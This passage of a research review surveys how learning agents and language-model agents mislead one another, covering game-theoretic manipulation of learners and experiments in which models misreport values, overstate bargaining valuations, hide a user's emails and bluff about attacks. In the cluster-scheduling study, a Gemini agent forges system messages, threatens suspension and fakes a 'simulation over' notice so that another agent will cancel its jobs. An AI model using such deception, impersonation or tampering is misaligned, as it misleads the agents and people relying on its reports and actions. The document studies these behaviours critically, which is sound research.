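In Wang and colleagues' circle and reaching tasks, agents trained with a distance penalty and a stability reward influenced their partners without false content. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage tasks, agents rewarded for individual gain sent false messages. An agent in the coverage tasks earns a point for each new cell, so more cells are always better and there is no target state. Manipulation therefore does not require a deviation penalty, which is consistent with the results for the evolved robots that misled each other with blue lights.

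Path planning is weaker evidence for this conclusion. In that task, an agent earns 1 point at its goal and 0 everywhere else. Because episodes have a fixed length, this is equivalent to losing 1 point whenever the agent is away from its goal, which is an all-or-nothing deviation penalty. The self-interested agent learned to send false messages under this penalty.

The comparison also can't show that distance penalties are safer. Wang and colleagues' robots had no way to send a false message, and their partners had nothing to infer from the robots' behaviour. The experiments also differ in whether the agents compete, how they learn and what the receivers do, so the form of the reward may not explain the difference in behaviour.

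Path planning would be a good task for separating these factors, and Blumenkamp and Prorok have published their code. An experimenter could replace the self-interested agent's reward with minus its distance to the goal and change nothing else. The agent gains nothing under the original reward by getting closer unless it eventually arrives. With a distance penalty, every step closer would increase its reward, so it might send false messages even when it cannot reach its goal before the episode ends.

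## Learners misled through the behaviour they learn from

Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent had a dedicated message channel. Many learners have no such channel and rely on information they infer from another agent's behaviour, as when developers train an AI system on human feedback. A learner might use this behaviour to estimate what the other agent needs or to decide which way to adjust its own actions. Sending a message in Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, but behaviour has consequences of its own, so an agent that acts misleadingly usually gives up some payoff.

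### A leader that estimates what a follower needs

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader and a follower with squared penalties. The follower knows a number $\zeta$, its type, and the leader doesn't. If the leader takes action $u$ and the follower takes action $v$, their costs are

$$c_L = (\zeta-u-v)^2 + 2u^2 + \beta v^2, \qquad c_F = (\zeta-u-v)^2 + v^2$$

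One can read $\zeta$ as an amount of work, and $u$ and $v$ as the two agents' contributions. Both agents incur a deviation penalty when the total differs from $\zeta$. Each also loses from its own effort, and the leader loses from the follower's effort too, with weight $\beta$, which is $3/2$ in the worked example.

The leader announces a rule in advance and acts after the follower. If it knows $\zeta$, its best rule in the example is $u = (\zeta - v)/3$, so it does a third of whatever the follower leaves undone. If there are 13 units of work, the follower's best choice is to do 4. The leader then does 3, and 6 stay undone. The leader would have chosen the same split if it had controlled both agents.

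A leader that doesn't know $\zeta$ must use an estimate $z$ instead, and the follower gains if this estimate is too high. With 13 units of work and an estimate of 39, the follower can do no work, the leader does all 13 units, and the follower's cost is zero. In this example, the leader's estimate that is best for the follower is always $3\zeta$.

The leader bases its estimate on noisy observations of the follower's effort. Followers with more work to do work harder, so a follower can raise the estimate only by working harder than it would like. Let $m$ be its extra effort, beyond what would be best for the current round alone. Apart from a constant due to noise, the follower's cost in each round is

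$$\tfrac{13}{9}\,m^2 + \tfrac{1}{13}\,(z-3\zeta)^2$$

The follower incurs the first term immediately, and the second shrinks in later rounds if the estimate rises.

The first term works like the distortion cost in the thermometer model, but here it comes from the follower's own penalty. As in that model, a squared cost never removes distortion entirely, so a follower that cares about later rounds gains from distorting at least a little whenever doing so brings the estimate closer to $3\zeta$.

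### When distortion helps the leader

The leader's regret is the extra cost it incurs because it doesn't know $\zeta$. To show that manipulation can lower this regret, Güçlü and colleagues give the leader a crude estimation rule, which takes the follower's last observed action and removes the effect of the leader's own previous estimate. If the follower is honest, the result averages $\frac{6}{13}\zeta$. The leader should then divide by $\frac{6}{13}$ to recover $\zeta$, but the crude rule skips that step, so when $\zeta$ is 1 the estimate averages 0.462.

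The follower would like an estimate of 3, so it pushes the estimate up, which also moves it closer to the true value of 1. A budget $c$ limits the average of $\frac{13}{9}m^2$ per round. The follower's best plan is to add the same extra effort in every round except the last, when there is no later estimate to influence. Over a long game, the leader's regret per round is then about

$$0.1461 - 0.0552\,m + 1.8846\,m^2$$

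The table follows from the formulas in the paper, with $\zeta = 1$ and observation noise of 0.3.

| Budget $c$ | Extra effort $m$ | Average estimate | Leader's regret per round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.462 | 0.1461 | – |
| 0.0003 | 0.014 | 0.476 | 0.1457 | −0.3% |
| 0.00124 | 0.029 | 0.491 | 0.1461 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.545 | 0.1546 | +5.8% |
| No limit | 0.128 | 0.590 | 0.1701 | +16% |

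Regret rises because of the follower's extra effort. A worse estimate can't explain the rise, since the average estimate gets closer to 1 all the way down the table. Because the leader underestimates the work, it does too little (0.02 on average instead of 0.23), and the follower already does more than the leader would choose (0.39 instead of 0.31). Extra effort from the follower widens both gaps. For small $m$, the better estimate lowers regret by about 0.41 per unit of $m$, but the extra effort raises it by 0.36. The net reduction is only about 0.05 per unit of $m$, and the squared term soon outweighs it.

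The benefit is at most about 0.3%, and it depends on the leader's estimate being wrong on average. If the estimate were right on average, any steady distortion would raise regret. The benefit also depends on how much the follower's effort costs the leader. With the same crude rule, a little distortion helps at $\beta = 1$, but even a little does harm at $\beta = 2$. The leader would gain far more from a better rule. Dividing by $\frac{6}{13}$ and averaging over all past rounds would bring its regret per round towards zero if the follower were honest.

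Here the receiver can gain from distortion, whereas in the thermometer model distortion harmed the receiver even when it lowered the agents' combined loss. This result comes from an exact calculation, not a simulation, and assumes a follower that knows the leader's estimation rule and plans against it.

### Why better estimation cannot solve the problem

Güçlü and colleagues also prove two general theorems about how fast regret grows. Let $C_T$ be the follower's total manipulation budget over $T$ rounds. Whatever estimation rule the leader uses, its worst-case regret over the $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as

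$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}$$

up to a constant factor. The second theorem shows that a simple averaging rule achieves this rate, even if the leader doesn't know the budget. If the total budget is fixed, regret per round therefore shrinks to zero. If the follower can afford the same amount of distortion in every round, regret per round never goes away.

The $\log T$ comes from noise. After $t$ honest observations, the squared error of the estimate is roughly proportional to $1/t$, and these errors add up to about $\log T$.

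The rest comes from imitation. Suppose the leader can accurately tell apart two followers with slightly different types. One of them can add a constant to its effort and act exactly like the other, so the leader can't distinguish them. The leader then settles on the wrong type, which is the outcome the imitator prefers. The more accurately the leader learns from honest behaviour, the more reliably this imitation works. The result holds even if the follower plans imperfectly, because a follower whose budget grows in proportion to $T$ can fall short of its best plan by a small fixed amount in every round. That makes the theorem more relevant to trained agents, which often miss the best policy.

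The averaging rule works because the leader knows the form of the follower's costs and is missing only one number. A leader that knows less can fail to learn even when no follower manipulates it. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers followers whose type changes at random from round to round. It proves that a leader cannot guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero if it knows nothing about the followers' possible payoffs and sees only their honest best responses.

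### Exploration that leaks

An agent's behaviour can also mislead a second agent about the effects of the second agent's own actions. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players that each try to lower their own cost. Each player sees only the cost of the action it has just taken, so it must experiment to learn whether a higher or lower action would reduce that cost.

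In the simplest case, each action is a single number. Player 1 plans to play $x_1$, but flips a coin $\mu$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and plays $x_1 + \delta\mu$, where $\delta$ is a small step. It observes its cost $J_1$ and computes $J_1\mu/\delta$. The average of this estimate over many flips is close to the slope of player 1's cost, so player 1 moves its action downhill. Player 2 experiments in the same way, but if its coin flips are independent of player 1's, their effect on player 1's estimate averages out.

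Suppose player 2 learns $\mu$ before it acts, and adds $c\delta\mu$ to its own action. For small steps, player 1's cost is then approximately

$$J_1 + \delta\mu\left(\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + c\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

After player 1 multiplies this by $\mu/\delta$ and averages over the two sides of the coin, the first $J_1$ cancels and the bracket remains. The first term in the bracket is the slope player 1 needs. The second is the effect of player 2's moves, which player 1 mistakes for the effect of its own, so it infers the wrong slope even though every cost it observes is accurate. The step size $\delta$ has cancelled, so smaller steps don't reduce the bias.

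The leak can cause a bias even if player 2 receives a noisy signal, or receives it only some of the time. When actions also have several components, the bias is $c\,\Gamma^\top\nabla_2 J_1$, where the matrix $\Gamma$ describes how closely the leaked signal follows player 1's exploration on average, and $\nabla_2 J_1$ is the effect of player 2's action on player 1's cost. If player 2 intercepts the signal three times in four, the bias is three-quarters as large as if it always did.

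Tang and colleagues prove that the players still converge, but to the neighbourhood of a different point, which they call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. The proof requires $c$ to be small enough, and each player's cost to curve upwards strongly enough compared with the players' effects on each other. At the original equilibrium $x^*$, the effect vanishes if

$$\Gamma^\top\nabla_2 J_1(x^*) = 0$$

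This holds if the leaked signal is uncorrelated with player 1's exploration, so that $\Gamma = 0$, or if the moves that player 2 can correlate with that exploration don't affect player 1's cost at $x^*$. If the expression isn't zero and $x^*$ isn't at the edge of the allowed range, even a small $c$ shifts the equilibrium.

This condition implies that a player can be immune if its only cost is a deviation penalty, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose player 1's only cost is the squared distance of $x_1 + x_2$ from a target it can reach. At equilibrium this cost is zero, and a small move by either player barely changes it, so the condition holds and player 1 is immune. If player 1 also has a cost for its own effort, as the leader above does, it stops short of the target and becomes vulnerable.

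### What the leak does in a resource game

Tang and colleagues simulated two players that divide their demand between two shared resources. Each player's cost rises when the other uses the same resource. Without deception, player 1's equilibrium demands for the two resources are 0.67 and 2, and player 2's are 2.67 and 1. In the simulation, player 2 intercepted a noisy version of player 1's exploration 75% of the time and used $c = 0.8$.

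At the original equilibrium, the true slopes of player 1's cost are zero, but with the leak player 1 would measure 0.4 and 1.2 on average. Whenever player 1 tries using more of a resource, player 2 tends to do the same, so player 1 overestimates how much the extra demand raises its cost. Player 1 cuts its demand to 0.48 and 1.44, and player 2 expands to 2.76 and 1.26. Player 2's cost falls by about 1.15. The cost functions imply that player 1's cost rises by about 0.77.

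Over 300 simulated runs, the players' average actions approached the point the theory predicts. When the researchers broke the correlation, for example by having player 1 draw a new random direction after the leak, learning returned to the original equilibrium.

Player 2 gained in this game, but shifting the equilibrium doesn't always help the deceiver. Another theorem gives conditions under which some choice of $c$ lowers the deceiver's cost. One condition is that player 1's action affects player 2's cost at the original equilibrium, since otherwise player 2 has nothing to gain from changing player 1's action.

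### The cost of acting like someone else

The follower in the quadratic game lost little from a small distortion, but an agent can lose much more by imitating a very different one. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, model a regulator that pays travellers to cycle and offers more to those less inclined to cycle. They fitted three traveller profiles to 34,198 trips in London. Without payment, travellers with the cycling profile cycle on 52% of trips, and those with the public-transport and car profiles on about 4% each. The regulator's best payments per cycled trip are zero for the cycling profile, 15p for the public-transport profile and 91p for the car profile.

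A cyclist would therefore like the regulator to think it is a driver. If the regulator believes whatever profile a traveller declares, the cyclist can claim to be a driver and go on cycling. If the regulator infers the profile from past trips, the cyclist has to behave like a driver, which means hardly ever cycling, and the regulator pays only for cycled trips. Even if the regulator is fully convinced, the higher payment is worth only about 5p a trip to the cyclist, while cycling less than it would like costs it about 17p.

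The table shows what a cyclist gains and loses by posing as someone else over 18 trips, averaged over 100 simulations. The amounts include both money and the value assigned to the traveller's preferences in the model.

| How the regulator identifies profiles | Cyclist poses as | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the declared profile | Public-transport user | £1.47 | £0 |
| Believes the declared profile | Driver | £10.04 | £0 |
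| Infers the profile from trips | Public-transport user | £0.36 | £3.34 |
| Infers the profile from trips | Driver | £0.49 | £3.36 |

Araldo and colleagues also prove a general limit. The gain on trip $t$ from posing as profile $r$ is at most

$$R_r\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)\,I_r}$$

Here $R_r$ is the impostor's expected benefit at the highest payment minus their expected benefit at the lowest. $I_r$ measures how much a single trip can reveal about which of the two profiles a traveller is following. Manipulation can't be profitable as long as this limit is below the lowest cost of posing. With the London numbers, the formula guarantees this for about 25 trips when a cyclist poses as a driver. But this pose is unprofitable for any number of trips, because the gain per trip can't exceed $R_r$, which is about 5p.

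The limit is lower when profiles are harder to tell apart, and Araldo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a traveller's profile may protect the regulator. But similar profiles are also easier to imitate. When two profiles differ only slightly in how often travellers cycle, the two effects roughly cancel in the formula for how long the guarantee lasts.

The results also depend on a restriction that Araldo and colleagues place on the impostor, who must pick one false profile and follow it throughout. They explicitly rule out longer-term planning. Under their classification rule, a cyclist free to choose each trip could do slightly better than by being honest. The regulator starts by treating everyone as a cyclist. If the cyclist leaves the bike at home on the first trip, they give up 36p, but the regulator then classifies them as a driver and they collect 91p on the second. This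 works only once, because the regulator then classifies them as a cyclist again, and changing that would take at least three more trips without the bike, at 36p each. *Learning to Lead* (2025) considers agents without this restriction, which can manipulate both their actions and their reports to raise their long-term reward.

### Could an agent learn to do this?

None of these manipulators learned to manipulate. Güçlü and colleagues' follower calculates its best plan, Tang and colleagues set $c$ by hand, and Araldo and colleagues' traveller follows a profile the researchers assign.

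Whether a trained agent would find the same strategies probably depends on how soon they benefit it. Under the leader's crude rule, extra effort in one round raises the estimate in the next, so a follower learning by trial and error could discover the connection quickly. Under the averaging rule, the same effort around round 100 raises the next estimate only about a fiftieth as much, and noise could easily hide the benefit. In the resource game, player 2 gains only after player 1 has gradually changed its demand, so player 2 would have to compare long stretches of play to learn a good value of $c$. The robots that learned to hold their partners in place had an easier problem because their partners responded by the next interaction.

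How much a learner can be exploited also depends on its learning rule. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, analyse the reverse situation, in which the agent that sets the terms is strategic and the one that responds is learning. They prove that the strategic agent can sometimes earn significantly more against a learner that favours the action with the best average record than against a responder that always gives its best reply. The strategic agent earns almost nothing extra against a learner that, in the long run, could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another.

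## Language-model agents that misreport to other agents

A language model can misreport to another agent without practising the task first. It writes its messages from a prompt that describes its role, its goal and the other agents. In the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models that had never played the forecasting game typically reported the true state plus their bias. Four studies from 2026 test for misreporting in groups of language-model agents.

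These agents have no reward in the sense used so far. Researchers may tell a model in its prompt that it earns points, and may count those points afterwards, but the count never changes the model. Any inclination to misreport comes from the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt. These studies can therefore show what a model does when it reads about an incentive, but not how training with a penalty would change it.

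### Keeping the better cells

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had two simulated drones explore a grid. In each round, a coordinator picks four cells and tells only the first drone, Agent 1, their locations and values, which range from −1 for a hazard to 2. Agent 1 passes this information to Agent 2, which has no map. Agent 2 picks a cell, and Agent 1 then picks from the remaining ones. Both agents aim first to maximise the team's total score, and then their own.

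The table shows the first round of one run.

| Cell | True value | Value Agent 1 reported |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 |

Agent 2 chose (0,2), which looked like the best cell, and got 1 point. Agent 1 took (1,2) and got 2. If the reports had been honest, Agent 2 would presumably have taken (1,2) and left Agent 1 with 1 point. The team scores 3 either way, so the false reports only moved a point from Agent 2 to Agent 1.

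The incentive combines two goals and has no target state. The team's score is the same whether the agent reports honestly or misreports, so the choice depends on the second goal, which favours misreporting. An agent that pursued both goals perfectly would mislead its partner, because neither goal includes accuracy. Huang and colleagues say that the failures in their experiments arose without explicit instruction, but they describe Agent 1's role as either passing the values on faithfully or distorting them. If the prompt also offered this choice, it suggested the behaviour.

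Over eight runs of four rounds each, Agent 1 reported 128 values, and 72 of them (56%) were false. It misreported in every run, between 6 and 12 times out of 16. Its most common false reports were a 1 for a 2 and a 2 for a 1, as you would expect from an agent trying to swap the two best cells. Copying errors would be unlikely to follow this pattern. But the experiment has only one condition, so it can't show how much of the misreporting would disappear if Agent 1 had no score of its own.

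In the run in the table, the deception seems less calibrated than Huang and colleagues describe. Agent 1 reported nine false values, although one per round would have been enough, because reporting the best cell as 0 makes the second-best cell look best. One of the extra false values was risky. In the last round, Agent 1 reported a hazard of −1 as a 1, and the team would have lost 2 points if Agent 2 had gone there instead of to the cell it chose.

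In all four rounds, Agent 2 chose the cell with the highest reported value, and each time that cell was really worth 1. Even if Agent 2 had been suspicious, it would have struggled to correct the reports. Agent 1 reported the best cell as 0 in the first round, 1 in the next two and −1 in the last, so no fixed correction would have recovered the true order.

### Wording, incentives and difficulty

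The relay task does not show whether the goal, the wording of the prompt or the situation contributes most to misreporting. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) varied all three in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, running 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They list the models as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the model identifiers in their appendix point to GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 rather than V4 Pro, so it is uncertain which versions they tested.

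Each environment has five versions of the prompt wording. One forbids manipulation, one permits it, and the three in between give the model a cooperative goal, no extra goal or a selfish goal. In the bargaining task, for example, the permissive version states that the model "may use strategic misrepresentation". Incentive and difficulty each have three levels, and an honest agent is less likely to achieve its goal at higher difficulty.

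The environments differ in what the agent can misrepresent:

- *Bargaining* (5,400 scenarios): two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state.
- *Village Commons* (540): six agents decide how much to pay into a shared pool, and can pledge an amount beforehand.
- *Inbox Triage* (1,080): an assistant sorts a user's email under pressure to hide messages on one topic.
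- *Debate* (4,140): a model argues for a false claim before three model jurors.
- *Sales* (1,350): a seller answers a scripted buyer's questions about a product.
- *Committee* (1,080): a member with a secret tie to one candidate rates all four.

Two of these have no receiving agent that could respond, because the buyer in Sales follows a script and the user in Inbox Triage is only a profile.

Zaman and colleagues divide the environments using a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. An assertive statement commits the speaker to a claim about the world, such as "this product has no known defects", and a commissive one to a future action, such as "I will pay ten tokens into the pool". They use "commissive" loosely to include manipulative actions like archiving a message.

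The table shows how strongly the main measure in each environment responded to each factor. Each number is the average absolute slope across the six models. Readers can compare numbers within a row, but Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing them between rows.

| Environment | Type | Main measure | Wording | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Commissive | Valuations overstated by more than 10% | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
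| Village Commons | Commissive | Tokens kept out of the pool | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Inbox Triage | Commissive | Extra hiding of messages on the topic | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Debate | Assertive | Jurors moved towards the false claim | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Sales | Assertive | Misleading or false answers | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Committee | Assertive | Excess rating for the favoured candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

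Difficulty had the largest effect in all three assertive tasks and the smallest in all three commissive ones. Zaman and colleagues developed this distinction between task types on five environments and then tested it on Inbox Triage. Before the test, they predicted that wording would matter at least twice as much as difficulty, and it mattered about six times as much.

The evidence for the split is still modest. The first five environments and Inbox Triage together include only three tasks of each type, and a test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.106, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The labels are also debatable, since a bargainer who overstates its valuation is making a false claim about a present fact.

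The measures may also explain part of the pattern. In Debate, "difficulty" is how far the jurors' initial beliefs are from the false claim, and the measure is whether they move towards it. The result depends on the jurors' resistance as well as the debater's willingness to mislead. In the seller and committee tasks, difficulty changes how much an agent can distort. A seller with a good product has nothing to hide, and a committee member can't overrate a strong candidate by much on a scale that stops at 20.

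How much a model manipulated in one task was also a poor predictor of how much it did so in another. The average rank correlation between pairs of the first five environments was 0.055, although with only six models each correlation is very uncertain. In Inbox Triage, Claude almost never hid messages, whatever the prompt's wording. Llama's suppression rate (how much more often it hid messages on the topic than other messages) was 0.72 under the permissive wording and 0.198 even when the prompt forbade suppression.

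### When an incentive in a prompt matters

In Bargaining, an agent that states a valuation $s_i$ while its partner states $s_j$ receives

$$100\cdot\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

tokens. An honest agent that values the tokens at 1 gets about one token against a partner that states 100. If it states 400 instead, it gets 80. There is no target to overshoot, so a larger lie always brings a larger share.

The incentive here is a distortion cost, an expected penalty for misstating a valuation, which the prompt gives as 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 roughly cancels the gain from lying when the two valuations are furthest apart. At 250, lying cannot be profitable, because there are only 100 tokens to win. The five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying at 250, but Llama's behavior barely changed.

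This penalty doesn't grow with the size of the lie, unlike the squared penalty in the thermometer model, so an agent that finds lying worthwhile has no reason to lie only slightly. Consistent with this, most models told large lies. When they lied, Gemini, Grok, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek overstated by more than 200 points in at least 76% of cases, compared with 6% for Claude and 1% for Llama.

The other environments state incentives in words. A seller, for instance, reads that nobody is tracking its performance, that it earns 10 points per sale, or that it earns 100 points per sale. Zaman and colleagues conclude that incentives matter only when they add new reward structure, and that restating a goal the agent already has does almost nothing. They count Bargaining and Committee (slopes of 0.250 and 0.181) as adding structure, and the other four environments (slopes from 0.010 to 0.079) as restatements.

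Committee doesn't fit this account well. The paper's appendix classes its incentive as purely verbal, so it seems to show that words can have an effect. The argument also compares slopes between environments, which the paper warns against. Within Inbox Triage, the verbal incentive had about three-quarters of the effect of the wording on average, but the models differed sharply. Gemini and Grok had slopes of 0.203 and 0.187, while the other four models were all below 0.05.

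Only one of the incentives that Zaman and colleagues tested clearly changed the payoff rule, and it had the largest effect in its environment. But it was also the only one that penalized lying rather than rewarding success, so either difference could explain the effect. A cleaner test would state the same penalty in two versions of Bargaining, as part of the payoff rule in one and as a general remark about performance in the other. Even then, the model would only read the penalty as text and would not be trained on it.

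None of the six environments uses a deviation penalty. They reward tokens, sales, persuasion or a favoured candidate's success. Inbox Triage comes closest, because at the highest incentive level messages on the unwanted topic count against the assistant's performance metric, much like a penalty with a target of zero. The assistant can improve the metric by hiding complaints without resolving any. But the prompt also hints at concealment, because even its "selfish" wording, which doesn't openly permit manipulation, asks the assistant to handle those messages "quietly".

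### Declared attacks and actual attacks

Agents in Village Commons can make false pledges, but the main measure there is how many tokens an agent keeps, whether or not it promised to contribute them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares words with later actions more directly. In its sustainability game, language-model agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out.

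An agent can attack one neighbour per turn and wins if its army is larger. For example, if an agent with five military units attacks a neighbour with two, each side loses two units, and the attacker can then seize up to three blocks of industry. In some versions of the game, agents announce their next attack, and the researchers compare the announcement with what the agent does. Some agents also have explicit permission to lie.

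Agents made deceptive announcements even without permission to deceive. With permission they did so more often, mainly by bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. The names suggest that bluffing means threatening an attack that never comes, diversion means naming one target and attacking another, and direct backstabbing means attacking a neighbour after signalling peace.

An agent can act differently from what it announced without having lied. It may honestly announce a plan to attack a neighbour and then change its mind when that neighbour builds a larger army. The announcement describes the agent's plan at the time, and the later action is only indirect evidence of that plan. Asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes the announcement would help separate lies from changes of mind, as long as the private answer was honest.

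Even without explicit permission to lie, the prompt isn't neutral. Some agents receive a record of how well their neighbours' past announcements matched what those neighbours did. The record is useful only if announcements can be false, so it may suggest lying to the agents that receive it.

The incentive is again mixed, because an agent gains by taking industry from its neighbours, but all agents suffer a sudden loss if the biosphere's stock reaches zero. No agent has a target level with a penalty that grows gradually as it moves away. When agents could see the current state of the biosphere, they depleted it more slowly and lied less. Bhandary and colleagues also found that announcements reduced the risk of extinction without reducing conflict, so the channel helped the group even though it carried some lies.

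A second falsehood in the game came from the researchers rather than from an agent's policy. They told the agents that green energy regenerates the biosphere, when it only slows the biosphere's decline. The results therefore describe agents with a mistaken view of their environment, which may have affected how they weighed conflict against conservation.

### Forged system messages

An agent can also misrepresent who is speaking. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mainly studies whether language models show consideration for one another. One of its settings uses Slurm, a program that queues jobs on a shared computing cluster. The first agent has six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which will fill both of the cluster's processors until just before a fixed cut-off. The second agent has six jobs of about 3 minutes each queued behind them, and none of these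 will finish unless the first agent gives up a slot.

The prompts set no score and don't mention competing, sharing or deceiving, though the agents can chat. Each prompt instructs the agent to work out its situation and act as it sees fit, and states that any unfinished job is lost. The incentive is therefore an implied gain, the completion of the agent's own jobs. The agents never received a penalty for completing fewer than six, though the incentive could be described that way.

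Cassel and colleagues tested five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) in every pairing, with 20 runs per pairing, for a total of 500 two-agent runs. In most runs, the second agent asked for a slot. But in ten messages, it impersonated the system to try to make the first agent cancel its own jobs. In one, it accused the first agent of violating the cluster's fair-share policy and threatened to suspend its account. In another, it announced that the simulation was over, congratulated the first agent on a perfect score and presented the cancellation as a final clean-up step.

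All ten messages came from Gemini, which was the second agent in 100 runs. Forgery therefore occurred in at most 10% of those runs and 2% of all runs, since some runs may have contained more than one forged message. Cassel and colleagues added this category after reading the transcripts, so the count needs confirmation on new runs. They also work at or with Anthropic, which makes Claude, but they identified forgeries from the messages rather than from another model's judgement.

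Cassel and colleagues counted 273 attempts to tamper with the task or the other agent, of which the forgeries were a small part. Gemini made 222 of the attempts. It tried at least once in 61% of its runs as the second agent and in 18% as the first, while no other model exceeded 11% in either role. Every model tampered more often as the second agent, as one would expect if distortion increases with distance from a goal. A simpler explanation is that the second agent had no other way to finish a job if its partner refused.

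The targets generally recognised the forgeries, which arrived as direct messages from the other agent, and could check claims about the cluster with the scheduler. A Kimi agent refused one such message with the reply, "I take instructions from my own task context, not chat." In another run, Kimi checked and rejected several invented stories from its partner, including a false report that a processor node had failed. When a node later did fail, Kimi accepted this because the scheduler reported it.

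Agent 2 in the drone experiment had no comparable source, and it followed false reports in every round of the run described above. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of being able to check.

Gemini gained no obvious advantage from deception. In the runs that passed the researchers' checks for tampering, first agents gave up 27.6% of their jobs when Gemini was the second agent and 27.5% when GPT-5.5 was. These averages include runs without any forged message, so they don't measure the effect of a forgery.

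### Signals that would reward exaggeration

Other tests by Cassel and colleagues show which signals an agent might gain from distorting. In one, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and helping another agent. The researchers wrote the other agent's message at five levels of distress, from none to extreme. Claude stayed with its own task when the distress was moderate or lower, but nearly always helped when it was high or extreme.

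This is the receiver's side of the problem with coupled homeostatic agents, where a partner might get more food by looking hungrier. Claude's response was close to a step function, so a sender might gain nothing by exaggerating unless it exaggerated enough to cross the threshold, in which case it would get help. No agent could exaggerate in this experiment, because the researchers wrote every message.

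Claude also treated other agents differently depending on which model they were labelled as. In another setting, it controlled a purchasing budget that a second agent needed. It gave money to GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when the researchers labelled that agent as Claude Opus 4.8, but to a real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, and the agent's actual model had no significant effect. An agent that could choose its own label would therefore gain by claiming to be Claude, even if it described its needs truthfully.

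## Language-model agents given target states or trained by reinforcement learning

The language models in the drone, bargaining and cluster experiments only read about their incentives, and none of those incentives was a deviation penalty. We therefore still don't know whether a language model that reads about a target will keep to it, or whether training on a reward changes how honestly a model reports. Researchers have studied these two questions separately.

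### The case for bounded goals

Many worries about AI start from an agent that always gains from having more of something. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues for agents that work more like living things, which need food and water but are harmed by too much of either. If such an agent pushes a quantity past its target, it fails at the goal it was pursuing. Pihlakas expects this to lower the stakes of each goal, giving the agent less reason to act in extreme or greedy ways.

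Having several bounded goals should strengthen the effect, because extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water. Under squared penalties, an agent that is 10 units short of water and 1 unit short of food gains 19 points from the next unit of water and only 1 from the next unit of food, so it seeks water first. For goals with no natural limit, such as collecting money, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, where each further unit is worth less than the last.

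Pihlakas built eight main test environments around these ideas, all small grids that an agent walks around. In one, the agent loses points whenever its food or drink level is too low or too high. Others add gold and silver coins, predators, or food that stops growing back once the agent has eaten it all. In the cooperation stage, an agent earns a score each time it lets another agent reach the resources, and this score has no target.

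### Do language models hold a target?

A language model can make some use of a distance score that it has never trained on. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) describes a test in which an early model, text-davinci-003, was given several paths of a robot arm towards a cup. Each path had a score based on how close the arm finished to the cup. The paths stopped 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way, with scores of roughly 70 to 90, and the model could to some extent produce a path that scored above 90. But the cup was also the next point in the series, so the model may have continued the pattern without using the scores. Paths that stopped at 40, 70 and 100% would distinguish the two explanations, because continuing that series overshoots the cup.

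*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested targets more directly. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models, which are far more capable. Each model performed four text-only tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, the prompt contained the rules, the current readings and the full history of actions and rewards, and the model replied with one or two whole numbers.

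The simplest task has a single level $H$ to keep near its target:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t$$

$a_t$ is the amount the model chooses to eat, and $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number from −5 to 3, so without food the level falls by 1 per step on average. The model can't eat a negative amount, so after an overshoot it has to wait for the level to fall. It earns one point per unit eaten. It loses 10 points per unit of deviation whenever the level is more than 10 units from the target. Both models mostly kept the level close to the target.

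They did much worse when they had to manage two independent levels, A and B. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to target for 41 steps. It then continued eating for B even though B was already too high, and finished with A 5 units above target and B 227 above. In another run, it increased the amount it ate for B, mostly by five units at a time, until it was eating 325 units at once and B was almost 11,000 above target. Under the scoring rule, it gained 325 points for eating those units and lost nearly 110,000 for the excess.

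After nearly 70 steps of mostly overfeeding B, GPT-4o mini could still do part of the task. When A dropped to 6 below target near the end of that run, the model's next reply was 6 for A and 0 for B, which corrected A exactly.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may copy the pattern of its own recent replies, which would fit the steady increases of five. It may fall back on a habit of maximising learned in training. Training may also simply add different goals together, which can make it acceptable to neglect one of them. Finally, long repetition may shift the model's internal state.

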